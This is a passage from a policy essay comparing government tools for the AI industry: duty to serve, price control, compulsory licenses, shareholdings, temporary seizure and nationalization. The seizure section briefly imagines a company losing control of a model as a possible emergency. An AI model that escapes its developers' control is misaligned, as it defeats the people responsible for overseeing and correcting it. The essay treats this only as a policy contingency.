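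A **duty to serve** suits cloud companies best, because smaller developers need their computers and some cloud companies compete with those developers. The argument for **price control** is the weakest. Competition is already lowering prices, and a utility's rate case often takes most of a year, during which a developer might release three or four models. Chip prices are a better target in theory, but a cap would not create more chips, and officials would have to decide who got them.

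**Compulsory licenses** would achieve less for AI than they did for German dyes or Bell's transistor, because AI patents don't include model weights and chip patents leave out most of what a manufacturer needs to know. Supervised access to older models could still help researchers and small companies.

**Shareholdings** need the least adaptation if the government buys nonvoting shares at market price and spreads its purchases across the industry. The public would then share the industry's profits, and its losses if the boom ends. Officials who want safer models should rely on a regulator instead.

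**Temporary seizure** might be justified in an emergency, such as when a company loses control of a model or refuses to shut down a data center that attackers are using. Wilson's railroad takeover lasted 26 months, long enough for about nine versions of Fable, so an AI law should limit a seizure to weeks unless Congress votes to extend it, and should require compensation. The law should also define an emergency in advance, so that a president can't use a contract dispute to justify a seizure.

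**Nationalization** would cost the government the most money and give it the least control. The government would have to pay something like the market price, persuade the researchers to stay, and compete with the remaining developers. Nationalization would also give the executive a dangerous amount of power. The case for it would be stronger if a single developer had a long lead and a model too dangerous for any private owner, since the government would then own something nobody else could soon copy. But the best open-weight model is about three months behind, so the government would have very little time to benefit from owning the leading developer.
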